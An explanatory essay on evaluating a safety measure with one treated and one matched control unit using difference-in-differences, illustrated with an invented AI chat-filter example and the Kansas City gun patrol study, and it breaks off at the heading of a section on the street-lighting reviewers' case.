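# Evaluating a safety measure with one treated unit and one matched control

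## The design, with two units and two periods

When an organisation introduces a safety measure at only one site, evaluators often judge it by comparing the change in harm at that site with the change over the same period at a similar site without the measure. A site can be an AI laboratory, a software product, a factory or a police district. The site that receives the measure is the *treated unit*, and the similar site is the *control unit*. The evaluator chooses the control unit, whereas an experiment would assign it at random, and this choice causes much of the design's difficulty.

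The comparison is the smallest case of what economists call difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and to John Snow, who published his work on cholera in London in 1855. They call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Many modern studies compare large groups of units; the basic comparison in that article is between 978 US counties and 1,222 others. The arithmetic is the same with one unit on each side, but the evidence is much weaker.

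### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

In an invented example, chat service A, which answers users' questions with a language model, adds a filter meant to block dangerous answers. A's reviewers confirmed 140 harmful outputs in the quarter before the change and 84 in the quarter after it. The count fell by 56, or 40 per cent, and the company would like to attribute the whole drop to the filter.

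But the count might have changed anyway. *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a UK government guide, gives the example of a leaflet campaign to cut household energy use. If an evaluator compares meter readings from before and after the leaflets go out, the season, the weather, a recession or a media campaign could each account for the difference. In a chat service, the count could change because of school holidays, a trick for getting round the model's safeguards that spreads on a forum and then stops working, or a change in how strictly the reviewers work. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, another UK government document, adds that developers tend to revise AI systems during the evaluation, which makes it hard to tie a later result to the original change.

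The QPIE guide accepts a plain before-and-after comparison only when the system is so simple that nothing but the policy could reasonably affect the result. Being unable to think of another explanation is not enough.

Outside changes can also hide an effect, or make a harmless policy look harmful. In 2014 some US states opened Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents. Sant'Anna (2026), in *Introduction to Difference-in-Differences*, gives the death rates for adults aged 20 to 64. In the average county of the expanding states the rate rose from 419.2 per 100,000 in 2013 to 428.5 in 2014, which on its own would suggest that health insurance kills people. In the states that did not expand, the rate rose from 474.0 to 483.1, almost exactly as much. (Counting each county by its population gives a different answer, 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000 with expansion,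 though neither estimate is statistically significant.)

### What the control unit supplies

The evaluator needs to know how many harmful outputs service A would have had in the second quarter without the filter. Nobody can observe this number, called the *counterfactual*, because A did add the filter, so the evaluator uses the control unit to estimate it. Suppose that chat service B resembles A, added nothing, and went from 140 harmful outputs to 150 over the same two quarters.

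| | Quarter before | Quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A (filter) | 140 | 84 | −56 |
| Service B (no filter) | 140 | 150 | +10 |

Something pushed B's count up by 10. If the same thing would have pushed A's count up by 10, then A without the filter would have reached 150. It recorded 84, so the estimated effect is 84 − 150 = −66. The usual way to write this is as a difference of two differences:

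(84 − 140) − (150 − 140) = −56 − 10 = −66

The estimate is larger than the before-and-after fall of 56 because it also counts the rise that B had and A did not as prevented by the filter.

Evaluators who work with counts of events often prefer to divide. A's second count is 0.60 of its first, B's is 1.07 of its first, and the *ratio of ratios* is

(84 ÷ 140) ÷ (150 ÷ 140) = 0.56

A value below 1 means a relative fall, here of 44 per cent. *The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations* (Wilson, 2022) recommends this ratio for crime prevention studies that report counts for a treated and a control area. Some publications invert the ratio. With the formula used in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (Braga and Weisburd, 2020), the same four numbers give 1.79, and a value above 1 means a relative fall, so it is worth checking the direction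 before interpreting the figure.

The two calculations are closely related. The difference in differences between the logarithms of the counts is −0.58, which converts back to a ratio of 0.56. In a blog post on crime counts, Wheeler does both calculations for a treated area where crimes fell from 50 to 30 and a control area where they fell from 60 to 55. Subtraction gives 15 fewer crimes, and division gives a ratio of 0.65, a relative fall of about 35 per cent.

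Strictly, the ratio compares rates rather than raw counts, which matters for an online product. Suppose that A lost a third of its traffic in the second quarter while B lost none. Lighter use alone would reduce A's harmful outputs from 140 to about 93. The ratio of ratios would be 0.84 when calculated per conversation, rather than the 0.56 given by raw counts. Whether to make this correction depends on why the users left. If the filter drove them away, the lost traffic is part of the filter's effect.

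The evaluator needs the first quarter to account for any difference between A and B that existed before the measure. In this example, comparing 84 with 150 in the second quarter gives the right answer, −66, but only because A and B start level. Sant'Anna gives a small made-up example where this comparison fails. Workers with low wages enter a training programme, and afterwards they earn an average of 25.5, compared with 31 for the workers who stayed out. The training seems to have lowered their wages by 5.5. But before the programme they earned 19, compared with 29 for the others. Their wages rose by 6.5 while the others' rose by 2, so the gain from training is 4.5.

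### What has to be true

The step from B's rise of 10 to A's missing 150 rests on an assumption with the name *parallel trends*: without the measure, the treated unit would have changed as the control unit did. Write A₁(0) for the count that A would have had in the second quarter with no filter, and A₀(0), B₀(0) and B₁(0) in the same way for the other three cells. The assumption is

A₁(0) − A₀(0) = B₁(0) − B₀(0)

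The counts in the last three cells are known, so the evaluator can solve the equation for the first. In the textbook version, each term is an expected value, meaning an average over a population of units. Sant'Anna stresses that the result holds for those averages and not automatically for the numbers in a sample. With one treated service and one control, the evaluator has only a single count to use for each average.

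With only two quarters of data, nobody can check whether A and B used to move together. The QPIE guide reserves its "strong" grade for difference-in-differences studies with good evidence that the two groups moved in parallel in the past, and it places a simple comparison of, say, Manchester with Birmingham among the weaker designs. A longer record would help but would not settle the question, because groups that moved in parallel for years can still diverge for reasons unrelated to the measure. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* (Kahn-Lang and Lang, 2019) plots the average heights of girls and boys by age. The lines run in parallel for years, then separate because girls reach puberty first. Someone who had only the earlier heights could not have predicted the separation.

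The second assumption, which statisticians call *no interference*, is that treating A does not affect B. In the Medicaid study, as Baker and colleagues explain, it means that an expansion in one county must not change deaths in the next. Interference is a greater worry with two chat services that compete for the same users. If B's ten extra harmful outputs came from people whom A's filter had turned away, then B's 150 does not show what A would have recorded without the filter. A's count would have stayed at 140, so the true effect on A would be −56, but the calculation would still return −66.

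The measure must also have no effect before it starts. If A announced the filter a month ahead and some users changed their behaviour immediately, the "before" count of 140 already includes part of the effect. In that case, Baker and colleagues would date the treatment from the announcement.

In practice, all of these assumptions are approximations. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024) treat them that way in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, and think parallel trends are unlikely to hold for many units over a long period. They may be more plausible for two similar products over two quarters, but if the approximation is bad, a single pair has no other units to average out the error.

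### Equal amounts or equal percentages

Parallel trends is the assumption that A would have changed "as B did", which can have more than one meaning, such as by the same amount or by the same percentage. When both services start at 140, these two meanings give the same result, because a rise of 10 is also a rise of about 7 per cent. In another invented example, A starts at 200 and B at 100. B adds nothing and rises to 120, while A adds the filter and rises to 230.

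If A would have gained as many harmful outputs as B, its counterfactual is 220 and the filter has added 10, which is the difference-in-differences. If A's count would have grown by the same percentage as B's, its counterfactual is 240 and the filter has prevented 10, which gives a ratio of ratios of 0.96. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because subtraction assumes equal absolute changes and division assumes equal percentage changes, which is the same as parallel trends in logarithms. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that an assumption that holds in one form will generally fail in the other.

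Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, identified essentially three situations in which the choice of scale makes no difference. In the first, the measure is assigned as if at random, so treated and control units would have had the same distribution of outcomes in each period without the measure. In the second, the distribution of outcomes without the measure doesn't change over time. In the third, the population is a mixture of a part that is as good as randomised and a part that is stable over time. The first two situations don't require difference-in-differences, because a single comparison would give the answer, between units in the first and over time in the second.

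They also proposed a test and tried it on wages in US states that raised their minimum wage. Over 2007 to 2015, the assumption implied a negative number of workers at some wages between five and seven dollars an hour, so the choice of scale had to be justified. The test uses the spread of outcomes within each group. Two services with one total each per quarter have no such spread, so the evaluator has to justify the scale from knowledge of the subject.

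Kahn-Lang and Lang give an example of such an argument. Using logarithms in a study of teenage births implied that, without any intervention, the rate in an area with 45 births per thousand would have fallen one and a half times as much as in an area with 30. They find this neither obviously right nor obviously wrong, because it depends on why births were falling. Similarly, if harmful outputs from the chat services rise because the whole market is growing, the larger service should gain more of them, and it makes sense to compare percentage changes. If they rise because one small group of people attacks every service equally hard, it makes more sense to compare absolute changes. When two defensible scales disagree and nobody has a good reason to prefer one, Kahn-Lang and Lang advise less confidence in any strong conclusion. In the case of 230 and 120, the evaluator then cannot say whether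 the filter helped.

### What "matched" means

The two services in the first example both start at 140 because the evaluator chose a control with the same starting value as the treated service. Matching means choosing a control unit that resembles the treated one on past outcomes, or on traits that affect the outcome, such as number of users, languages, the underlying model, and the age of the customers. It mostly removes the problem of scale and makes parallel trends more plausible.

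Matching is not randomisation. The QPIE guide says that a well-matched comparison group can be treated as though chance had created it, but its list of drawbacks warns that relevant differences may remain which nobody measured or knew of. That warning deserves more weight when there is only one pair. A's 140 harmful outputs might be mostly advice on self-harm to teenagers, and B's 140 mostly malicious code. Although the totals match, a new trick for extracting malicious code would then raise B's count but not A's. The guide also asks for a sufficient number of groups when evaluators match whole groups rather than individuals, and one pair hardly meets that condition.

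Assigning the measure by coin toss would solve only part of the problem. The company would no longer choose which service receives it, but all the differences between A and B would remain, because random allocation evens out differences only across many units.

Kahn-Lang and Lang ask every study of this kind to explain why the two sides started at different levels, and why the cause of that difference would not also affect their trends. Matching on the level makes this question easy to overlook but does not answer it. For a matched pair, the question can be restated as why A added a filter when B, with the same count, did not.

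A company with a larger safety team might adopt the filter and retrain its model in the same quarter, and the retraining would not show up in B's figures.

Even if A and B are a fair match, the −66 and the 0.56 leave three questions open. The first is how large a gap chance and selection could produce without the filter. Counts vary by chance, and companies tend to act after a bad quarter, when the next one would probably have been better anyway (regression to the mean). The second is whether some of the harm that disappeared from A turned up at B. The third is what one may conclude if other outcomes at A, such as reports of harassment between users, did not change while harmful outputs fell.

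## A field study with one pair: gun patrols in Kansas City, 1992–93

For 29 weeks from July 1992, police in Kansas City, Missouri, sent extra night patrols into one small part of the city to look for illegally carried guns. Sherman, Shaw and Rogan (1995), in *The Kansas City Gun Experiment*, compared the change in gun crime there with the change in one similar area several miles away. The study has the same form as the example of the two chat services, but it has real counts and much more information about each unit. Despite the word "experiment" in the title, nobody assigned the patrols at random, and Sherman and Rogan describe the design as quasi-experimental in their journal article on the study, *Effects of Gun Seizures on Gun Violence* (1995).

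### Choosing the two areas

The units are patrol beats, the small areas into which the police department divides the city. In 1991 the department won a federal grant under the Weed and Seed programme, which gave it wide freedom to decide what to do. The grant already covered beat 144 when police and researchers planned the work. That beat had the second-highest number of drive-by shootings in the city in 1991, and its homicide rate was about 20 times the national average. Because gun crime was so high there, the planners chose it as their main target and the study's outcome, and they spent the money for overtime and extra cars on finding guns.

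A second federal grant paid the University of Maryland to evaluate the programme, so the researchers could help design it before it began. They chose beat 242 as the control unit, mainly because it had 25 drive-by shootings in 1991 against 24 in beat 144. The two beats were less alike on other measures.

| 1991 | Beat 144 (treated) | Beat 242 (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-by shootings | 24 | 25 |
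| Gun crimes | 183 | 252 |
| Gun crimes per 1,000 residents | 40 | 31 |
| Homicides | 8 | 11 |
| Population | 4,528 | 8,142 |
| Residential blocks | 80 | 150 |
| Residents per square mile | 7,075 | 4,308 |
| Median value of a land parcel | $14,181 | $23,953 |
| Vacant land parcels | 34% | 14% |
| Adults over 25 with a high-school education | 53% | 73% |

Sherman and colleagues say the main difference between the beats was size. Beat 242 had almost twice the population and three times the land, including a park. They describe its house prices as slightly higher, but the median parcel was worth 69 per cent more. Size alone does not distort the ratio of ratios, as long as neither population changed much within the year. The poorer, denser beat could still respond differently to whatever was driving gun crime in the city.

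Past trends are more reassuring. In their systematic review, *Police strategies to reduce illegal possession and carrying of firearms*, Koper and Mayo-Wilson (2012) looked at monthly gun crimes in both beats from 1989. The counts fluctuated around a fairly stable level until the middle of 1991, then rose in both beats before the patrols began. Unlike the two chat services, then, the beats had three and a half years of roughly similar movement to support the assumption of parallel trends.

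### The patrols

Four officers on overtime worked from 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. in two cars, focusing on places in beat 144 where a computer analysis had found clusters of gun crime. They looked for guns, mostly by stopping cars for traffic offences, and did not answer calls from the public. They found almost half of the guns when searching people they had arrested, and the rest in plain view or when frisking people for the officers' safety.

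The patrols went out on 200 nights, 24 of them with only two officers, totalling 4,512 officer-hours. The officers reported that the two cars together spent only 3.27 of their 12 car-hours a night, or 27 per cent, patrolling the beat itself. The rest went on processing arrests, other duties and some patrolling elsewhere. Inside and outside the beat, the officers issued 1,090 traffic citations, checked 948 cars and 532 pedestrians, and made 616 arrests. A researcher from the university rode with them for 300 hours.

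The overtime patrols seized 29 guns. Other police units seized 47 in beat 144 during the same half-year, about as many as the 46 police had seized there in the previous half-year. The overtime patrols therefore account for nearly all of the rise from 46 to 76. Police took 14 of the 76 for "safekeeping" and would usually return such guns to their registered owners on request.

Beat 242 had no money for extra patrols, and seizures there fell from 85 to 72. The number and duties of its officers did not change, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The Kansas City Gun Experiment* (1994), a two-page summary that preceded the full account.

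### Gun crime before and during the patrols

The researchers counted an offence as a gun crime if the report mentioned an offender using a gun. Most were aggravated assaults and armed robberies, but the count also included property damage. They compared the 29 weeks of patrols with the 29 weeks immediately before, and did the same for the seven beats that border beat 144.

| Area | 17 Dec 1991 – 6 July 1992 | 7 July 1992 – 25 Jan 1993 | Change |
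|---|---|---|---|
| Beat 144 (treated) | 169 | 86 | −49% |
| Beat 242 (control) | 184 | 192 | +4% |
| Adjoining beat 141 | 76 | 57 | −25% |
| Adjoining beat 142 | 106 | 84 | −21% |
| Adjoining beat 143 | 39 | 44 | +13% |
| Adjoining beat 213 | 143 | 158 | +10% |
| Adjoining beat 214 | 104 | 138 | +33% |
| Adjoining beat 331 | 143 | 175 | +22% |
| Adjoining beat 332 | 153 | 160 | +5% |
| All Kansas City | 4,359 | 4,287 | −2% |

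The difference-in-differences is (86 − 169) − (192 − 184) = −91 gun crimes. The ratio of ratios is (86 ÷ 169) ÷ (192 ÷ 184) = 0.49, a relative fall of 51 per cent. The choice of scale hardly matters here because the two beats started with similar counts. The counterfactual for beat 144 is 177 gun crimes assuming both beats would have changed by the same amount, and 176 assuming the same percentage.

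Sherman and colleagues report neither calculation. Their main figures, a fall of 49 per cent and 83 fewer gun crimes, come from beat 144 alone. The rates they derive from those figures, one gun crime prevented for every 54 officer-hours and more than two for every gun seized, therefore also come from that beat alone. They used beat 242 to check that gun crime had not also fallen where there were no extra patrols. The city total, which provides a further check, fell by only 72, so gun crime outside beat 144 rose very slightly, from 4,190 to 4,201.

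### The statistical tests

The main test was a t-test, which compared the change in average weekly gun crimes, from before the patrols to during them, with the variation from week to week. In beat 144 the average fell from 5.8 gun crimes a week to 3.0, a statistically significant drop at the 5 per cent level. Gun crime did not change significantly in beat 242, in any adjoining beat or in the city as a whole. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, points out that this test treats the weekly counts as independent. If bad weeks tend to follow one another, 29 weeks of counts provide less information than 29 independent weeks would.

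The researchers therefore also fitted an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model, in which each week's count can depend on earlier weeks, and used it to estimate a sudden change on 7 July 1992. They used 52 weeks of data on each side of that date so that both halves covered every season. The second half included 23 weeks from after the patrols ended. Sherman had studied other police crackdowns and expected the effect to linger.

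Koper and Mayo-Wilson give the journal article's estimates for this longer period. Gun crimes fell by 2.6 a week in beat 144, or about 44 per cent, and by 0.75 a week in the control, beat 242, though the fall in the control was not significant. Subtracting the control's change leaves a relative fall of about 1.8 gun crimes a week.

In a third analysis, Sherman and colleagues compared 1992 with 1991 by quarter and by half-year in each beat. They used chi-square tests, which compare counts in categories. They say the results were similar however they examined the data.

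But a significant fall in one beat and no significant change in the other do not show that the two changes differ significantly, and the design is meant to estimate that difference. The sources disagree on whether anyone tested it. CrimeSolutions, which considers the evidence on gun crime inconclusive, lists a chi-square test comparing the treated beat with the control. Koper and Mayo-Wilson write that the evaluators reported no direct test comparing the two beats.

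### Drive-by shootings and the pause in 1993

Drive-by shootings fell from 7 to 1 in beat 144 and rose from 6 to 12 in beat 242. The ratio of ratios is 0.07, much lower than the 0.49 for all gun crime, but it is based on only 26 shootings.

The first round of funding ran out in January 1993, and the patrols stopped. Gun crime in beat 144 gradually rose over the next five months. The patrols resumed with new funding for the second half of the year (the National Institute of Justice dates their return to June). Gun crime fell again, though less consistently than the first time.

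This sequence is better evidence than a single fall. An unrelated event in beat 144 in July 1992, a *unit-level shock*, could explain the first drop. To explain the whole pattern, its effect would have to fade when the patrols stopped, and a similar event would have to occur when they resumed. However, Sherman and colleagues show gun crime in 1993 only as a line on a monthly graph, and Koper and Mayo-Wilson found too little detail about the second round of patrols to count it as a separate test.

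The researchers did use the second round in their analysis of rarer crimes. They divided 1991 to 1993 into six half-years, two with patrols and four without. Drive-by shootings and homicides were both lower in the half-years with patrols in beat 144, but not in beat 242. Sherman and colleagues call both reductions significant, but according to Koper and Mayo-Wilson, the result for drive-by shootings was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

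### What the researchers inferred

They mainly conclude that patrols in gun crime hot spots can reduce gun crime by increasing seizures of illegally carried guns. They concede that 29 guns seem very few in a city with perhaps 100,000 handguns, but they offer several ways in which the patrols could have prevented 83 crimes. A gun carried through a hot spot at night may be far more likely to be used soon than the average gun. The arrests may also have taken some frequent offenders off the streets. If a tenth of the 170 state and federal arrests each put such a person in jail for six months, those 17 people would only need to have been kept from committing about five gun crimes each.

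Sherman and colleagues suggest that deterrence may be an even more plausible explanation. The officers stopped, cited or arrested people 3,186 times, and this may have persuaded many of those people, and others who saw it happen, to leave their guns at home. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also concluded that there was no measurable displacement of gun crime to the seven surrounding beats. Gun crime rose in five of them and fell in two, but none of the changes was significant in the t-tests, and the researchers considered them small enough to be due to chance. The ARIMA models showed significant falls in beats 141 and 143, although gun crime in beat 143 had risen slightly in the 29-week comparison. The researchers found no displacement of drive-by shootings to the surrounding beats either, but their claim covers only local displacement.

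Finally, they inferred that the patrols affected only gun crime. In both beats, they found no change in calls to the police about violence, property crime or disorder, or in reported violent or property offences. They also found no change in total calls or total reported offences. They attribute the lack of change to the patrols' exclusive focus on guns. They give no counts for these outcomes, so a reader cannot tell how large a change would have had to be for them to detect it.

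Residents also answered surveys before and after the patrols. People in beat 144 became less afraid of crime and more satisfied with their neighbourhood than people in beat 242, but they were only marginally more likely to say that the shooting problem had improved.

### A fall that began before the patrols

Gun crime in beat 144 started to fall sharply in June 1992, the month before the first patrol, and kept falling after the patrols began. From March to May, officers had gone door to door, telling residents about a new crackdown on gun carrying and asking them to report gun carriers to an anonymous hotline. They explained the scheme to 786 adults, and 756 said they would be willing to call. The hotline received two calls, yet the fall in gun crime began the month after the visits ended.

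Gun seizures cannot explain the fall in June, because police seized fewer guns in the beat that spring. Sherman and colleagues think either that the visits deterred people as word of the crackdown spread, or that the fall was a random fluctuation like one they point to in the same beat between August and October 1991. They add that Shaw found a drop in total serious crime in beat 144 that also began in June, and they take this as a sign that the visits may have worked. But Shaw's result is hard to reconcile with their own finding that total offences did not change.

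Both explanations complicate the comparison of 169 with 86. The "before" period ends on 6 July, so it includes about five weeks of lower gun crime. If the visits caused the fall, the treatment began in the spring with the announcement of the crackdown, and some of the improvement after 7 July may be due to the visits rather than the patrols. The count of 169 would also be too low a baseline for judging the whole campaign. If the fall was a random fluctuation, gun crime might have stayed lower for a while without the patrols.

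### The researchers' cautions

Sherman and colleagues say they knew from the outset that a fall in gun crime would not prove that seizing more guns had caused it, because the design "could not eliminate all competing explanations". They thought such a result would justify further research and could also support extending the patrols, whatever the reason for their success. The list of key findings at the front of their account, however, presents the reduction in gun crime as a result of the increase in seizures.

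They are firmer about replication, calling the need for it a major caution. They write that only repeated tests would show whether the policy could predictably reduce gun crime without displacing all of it. Sherman had reason to be careful, because replications of an earlier study he co-wrote, on arrests for domestic assault, had produced more mixed results. The researchers also warn that gun patrols could damage relations between police and residents, endanger officers, or provoke more crime by increasing defiance among the young people they stop. By the time they published these warnings in January 1995, police in Indianapolis had introduced a city-wide version of the patrols.

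## Theory: how uncertain an estimate from four numbers is

Gun crime in beat 144 fell by half relative to beat 242. To judge whether that could have happened without the patrols, an evaluator needs to know how much gun crime in a single beat ordinarily varies from one half-year to the next. These four counts, like any four from one treated and one control unit, contain no information about that variation.

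### Four numbers and four unknowns

Economists usually write the comparison as a model in which every outcome is a sum:

outcome = unit level + period level + effect + unit-level shock

The unit level covers permanent differences between the units, and the period level covers whatever raises or lowers both units' numbers in the same period. The effect appears only in the treated unit's second period. The shock is everything else that affects one unit in one period, such as a feud between two gangs in one police beat.

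For the two chat services, let a and b be the usual numbers of harmful outputs at A and B, p the change common to both between the quarters, f the effect of the filter, and e₁ to e₄ the shocks:

A before: 140 = a + e₁
A after: 84 = a + p + f + e₂
B before: 140 = b + e₃
B after: 150 = b + p + e₄

With every shock set to zero, the solution is a = 140, b = 140, p = 10 and f = −66, and the model fits the data exactly. It would fit any other four numbers just as well. Statisticians normally estimate the size of the shocks from the differences between the data and the fitted model, but here there are none. The model has zero *degrees of freedom*, the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters. Imbens and Wooldridge (2008), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimation*, describe the result as a perfect fit with no residual variance. Similarly, two points can't show how widely the data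 scatter around a line, because a straight line can always be drawn through both.

A perfect fit does not mean that the shocks were zero. They are hidden in the estimate:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = f + (e₂ − e₁) − (e₄ − e₃)

If the four shocks are independent and each has variance s², their variances add whether the shocks themselves are added or subtracted, so they contribute 4s² to the variance of the estimate. Its standard deviation is therefore at least 2s. A shock that lasts through both quarters cancels out because it acts like part of the unit level. A shock that hits both services equally also cancels out.

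If harmful outputs were independent events, the count in each quarter would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of the estimate would then be about 140 + 84 + 140 + 150 = 514, and a 95 per cent interval would run from −110 to −22. Shocks with a standard deviation s of 13 harmful outputs a quarter, about 9 per cent of the starting count, would add 676 to the variance, and the interval would then just include zero. The evaluator cannot tell from the four counts whether s is 3, 13 or 30.

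More users would not solve this, because some of the variation affects all users of a service together. Suppose each service's count swings by about 10 per cent from quarter to quarter for reasons specific to that service. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of ratios is then 0.27. If both services had a hundred times as many users and harmful outputs, the randomness of individual events would almost vanish, but the standard error would only fall to 0.20. Even with unlimited traffic, a relative fall of less than about a third would not be statistically significant.

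### Donald and Lang's argument

In 2007 the economists Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang proposed a method for studies that have data on many individuals but only a few groups. Their method, which Wooldridge (2009) sets out in *Estimating Average Treatment Effects*, treats whatever is particular to a group as a random draw that all its members share. Data on thousands of members give a precise average for the group, but they still contain only one draw. Donald and Lang therefore analyse the group averages, so each group counts as one observation. With G groups and a single treatment variable, the test has G − 2 degrees of freedom. With two groups it has none, and the same is true when each group contributes a before-and-after change instead of an average.

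They do not dispute the estimate, which is still the ordinary difference-in-differences. Their criticism concerns the standard error, which nobody can calculate from two groups under their model. Without a standard error, there is no confidence interval or p-value either. Wooldridge stresses that this criticism has nothing to do with whether the comparison is a good one.

The argument applies to famous studies such as David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 paper on the minimum wage. It compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992. The 410 restaurants do not provide hundreds of degrees of freedom, because a slump in Pennsylvania that did not reach New Jersey would have affected all the Pennsylvania restaurants, and surveying more of them would only have measured the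 slump more precisely. Wooldridge cites the study as a comparison for which the Donald and Lang approach allows no inference.

Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, agree that the usual standard errors are inappropriate for such studies if there are group-level shocks. They suggest that Card and Krueger could also have collected data from many other states, although those states would have been worse matches. They present this as a check on the original analysis, not a substitute for it.

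Statistical software will often print a standard error anyway. A common choice is the cluster-robust standard error, which allows for shocks shared within a group and estimates their size separately for treated and control groups. Ferman and Pinto (2015) point out in *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity* that with one treated group, the treated part of that estimate is exactly zero. The model fits the treated group perfectly, so the standard error is calculated as if that group had no shocks.

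Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated datasets with one treated unit, 100 control units and no treatment effect. They tested for an effect using the counterpart of the cluster-robust standard error for a simple comparison of averages. A test at the 5 per cent level should find an effect in 5 per cent of such datasets, but this one found an effect in 84 per cent. A study with a single pair has even less information, because it has one control unit instead of 100. MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, report that cluster-robust standard errors are often too small by a factor of five or more when only one group is treated. Alvarez and colleagues advise researchers with one treated group not to report them.

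### The case against giving up

Wooldridge thinks that comparing two groups can be informative. He and Imbens use the example of workers' compensation, which pays people who are off work because of an injury. Bruce Meyer, Kip Viscusi and David Durbin studied what happened when a state raised the cap on the earnings that the scheme covered. High earners could receive more, while low earners in the same state were unaffected and served as the control group. In Kentucky, with 5,626 observations, time off work rose by about 19 per cent among high earners relative to low earners, and the estimate was 2.76 times its standard error. In Michigan the estimate was also about 19 per cent, but with only 1,524 observations it was 1.22 times its standard error and not significant.

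Imbens and Wooldridge point out that ordinary sampling error was already large enough to make the Michigan result inconclusive, so the usual method hardly produces false certainty. They also find it hard to believe that using low earners in the same state and period as the control group adds far more uncertainty than sampling error does.

The second point is stronger, and it depends on how closely related the two groups are. A recession in Kentucky would affect high and low earners roughly alike. Two police beats several miles apart have fewer shocks in common, and two AI companies with different models and customers may have fewer still. Sampling error alone would typically make the two states' estimates differ by about 17 percentage points, so their near-identical results are partly luck and are weak evidence about the size of the shocks.

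Still, the objection changes the practical conclusion. If the variance cannot be estimated from the two counts in each unit, it has to be assumed or estimated from data on similar units. An evaluator can then state how large the shocks would have to be to overturn the result.

### Intervals for the Kansas City estimate

The published accounts of the Kansas City patrols do not give an interval for the ratio of ratios. The intervals here are newly calculated from the published counts of gun crimes in the two beats.

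The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of that logarithm is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

1/169 + 1/86 + 1/184 + 1/192 = 0.0282

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.168. The logarithm of 0.49 is −0.72, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −1.05 and −0.39. Taking exponentials gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.35 to 0.68, a relative fall of 32 to 65 per cent.

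This interval allows for the randomness of independent crimes but not for unit-level shocks. Such shocks cause *overdispersion*, meaning that the counts vary more than counts of independent events would. The overdispersion factor is the variance divided by the mean, so it equals 1 for a Poisson distribution. To allow for overdispersion, the evaluator multiplies the variance of 0.0282 by this factor. The last column below gives the size of the shocks that would produce each factor in a beat with 184 gun crimes per half-year.

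| Overdispersion factor | 95% interval for the ratio of ratios | Typical shock per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35–0.68 | none |
| 3.6 | 0.26–0.91 | 12% |
| 4.8 | 0.24–1.00 | 14% |
| 15 | 0.14–1.74 | 28% |

The estimate stops being significant when its variance is inflated by a factor of about 4.8. If gun crime in a single beat typically differs by 14 per cent or more from its expected level in a half-year, the Kansas City counts are compatible with the patrols having had no effect. With a factor of 15, they are also compatible with a 74 per cent rise in gun crime relative to the control beat.

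The control beat's counts don't help in choosing a row, because two counts can easily be close together by luck. The variance of 184 and 192 is 32 and their mean is 188, which gives a factor of 0.17. Taken literally, this would mean that gun crime is far steadier than random events.

### The dispute over street lighting

The factors 3.6 and 15 come from an argument about street lighting. In 2002, the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh reviewed 13 studies for the British Home Office, each comparing an area that received brighter lights with one that did not. They reduced every study to one count before and one after in each area, even where more data existed (Marchant and Norman, 2025, *To Determine if Changing to White Light Street Lamps Reduces…*). They calculated their intervals with the sum of reciprocals and concluded that better lighting reduces crime.

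In 2004 the statistician Paul Marchant objected that crime counts vary far more than this formula allows. Farrington and Welsh agreed that some correction was necessary and multiplied the variance by 3.6, but their overall result was still significant. Marchant then argued in *Failing To Measure Any Effect Of Increased Lighting On Crime* that 3.6 measured the wrong kind of variation. It came from a survey of households in one of the studies, in Dudley, and is the variance of the number of crimes per household divided by the mean. It is high because some households suffer several crimes while most suffer none. But crime also rises and falls across a whole neighbourhood at once, for instance when a prolific burglar moves in or goes to prison.

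Marchant accounts for this with a second multiplier from survey statistics, the *design effect*, equal to 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of households and ρ is the correlation between the experiences of different households in the same area. Even a very small correlation matters. With the 431 households in Dudley's relit area and a correlation of 0.01, chosen here for illustration, the design effect is 5.3, and the total factor is 3.6 × 5.3 = 19. Marchant compares treating households as independent to counting sneezes instead of patients in a trial of a cold remedy, where 66 sneezes from six people are not 66 independent observations. In his submission in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Written Evidence*, he calls this the "unit of analysis error", because the treatment goes to whole areas and not to individuals. Donald and Lang object to counting restaurants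 for essentially the same reason.

#### Which average to use

Marchant also estimated the factor directly from the 13 comparison areas, which had no new lighting. For each area he divided the variance of its two counts by their mean. The results range from 0.008 in Stoke-on-Trent to 58 in Atlanta, with an arithmetic mean of 15 and a geometric mean (the thirteenth root of their product) of 2.79. Farrington and Welsh had reported an average of 2.07 for the same areas, and Marchant presumes that they used a geometric mean.

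Marchant defends the arithmetic mean by considering an area where nothing changes and the counts have a true overdispersion factor D. If the counts are large enough to be roughly normal, the factor calculated from two of them follows D times a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the calculated factors average D. It is also extremely skewed, with many values near zero and a few very large ones. Marchant simulated 1,000 pairs of counts with a true factor of 16. The calculated factors ranged from 0.00001 to 176, and their arithmetic mean was 16.9.

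The geometric mean gives great weight to values near zero, which arise whenever two counts are close. For this distribution it is only about 0.28 times D. A geometric mean of 2.79 therefore points to a true factor of about 10, so Marchant is right on this narrow question.

He found a similar figure in burglary counts from 124 areas over three years. After he removed one anomalous area and those without counts for successive years, the mean factor was a little more than 10. He gives the estimate of 15 a standard error of about 7, and says nobody can know the factor in any one study with any precision.

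#### The reviewers' case

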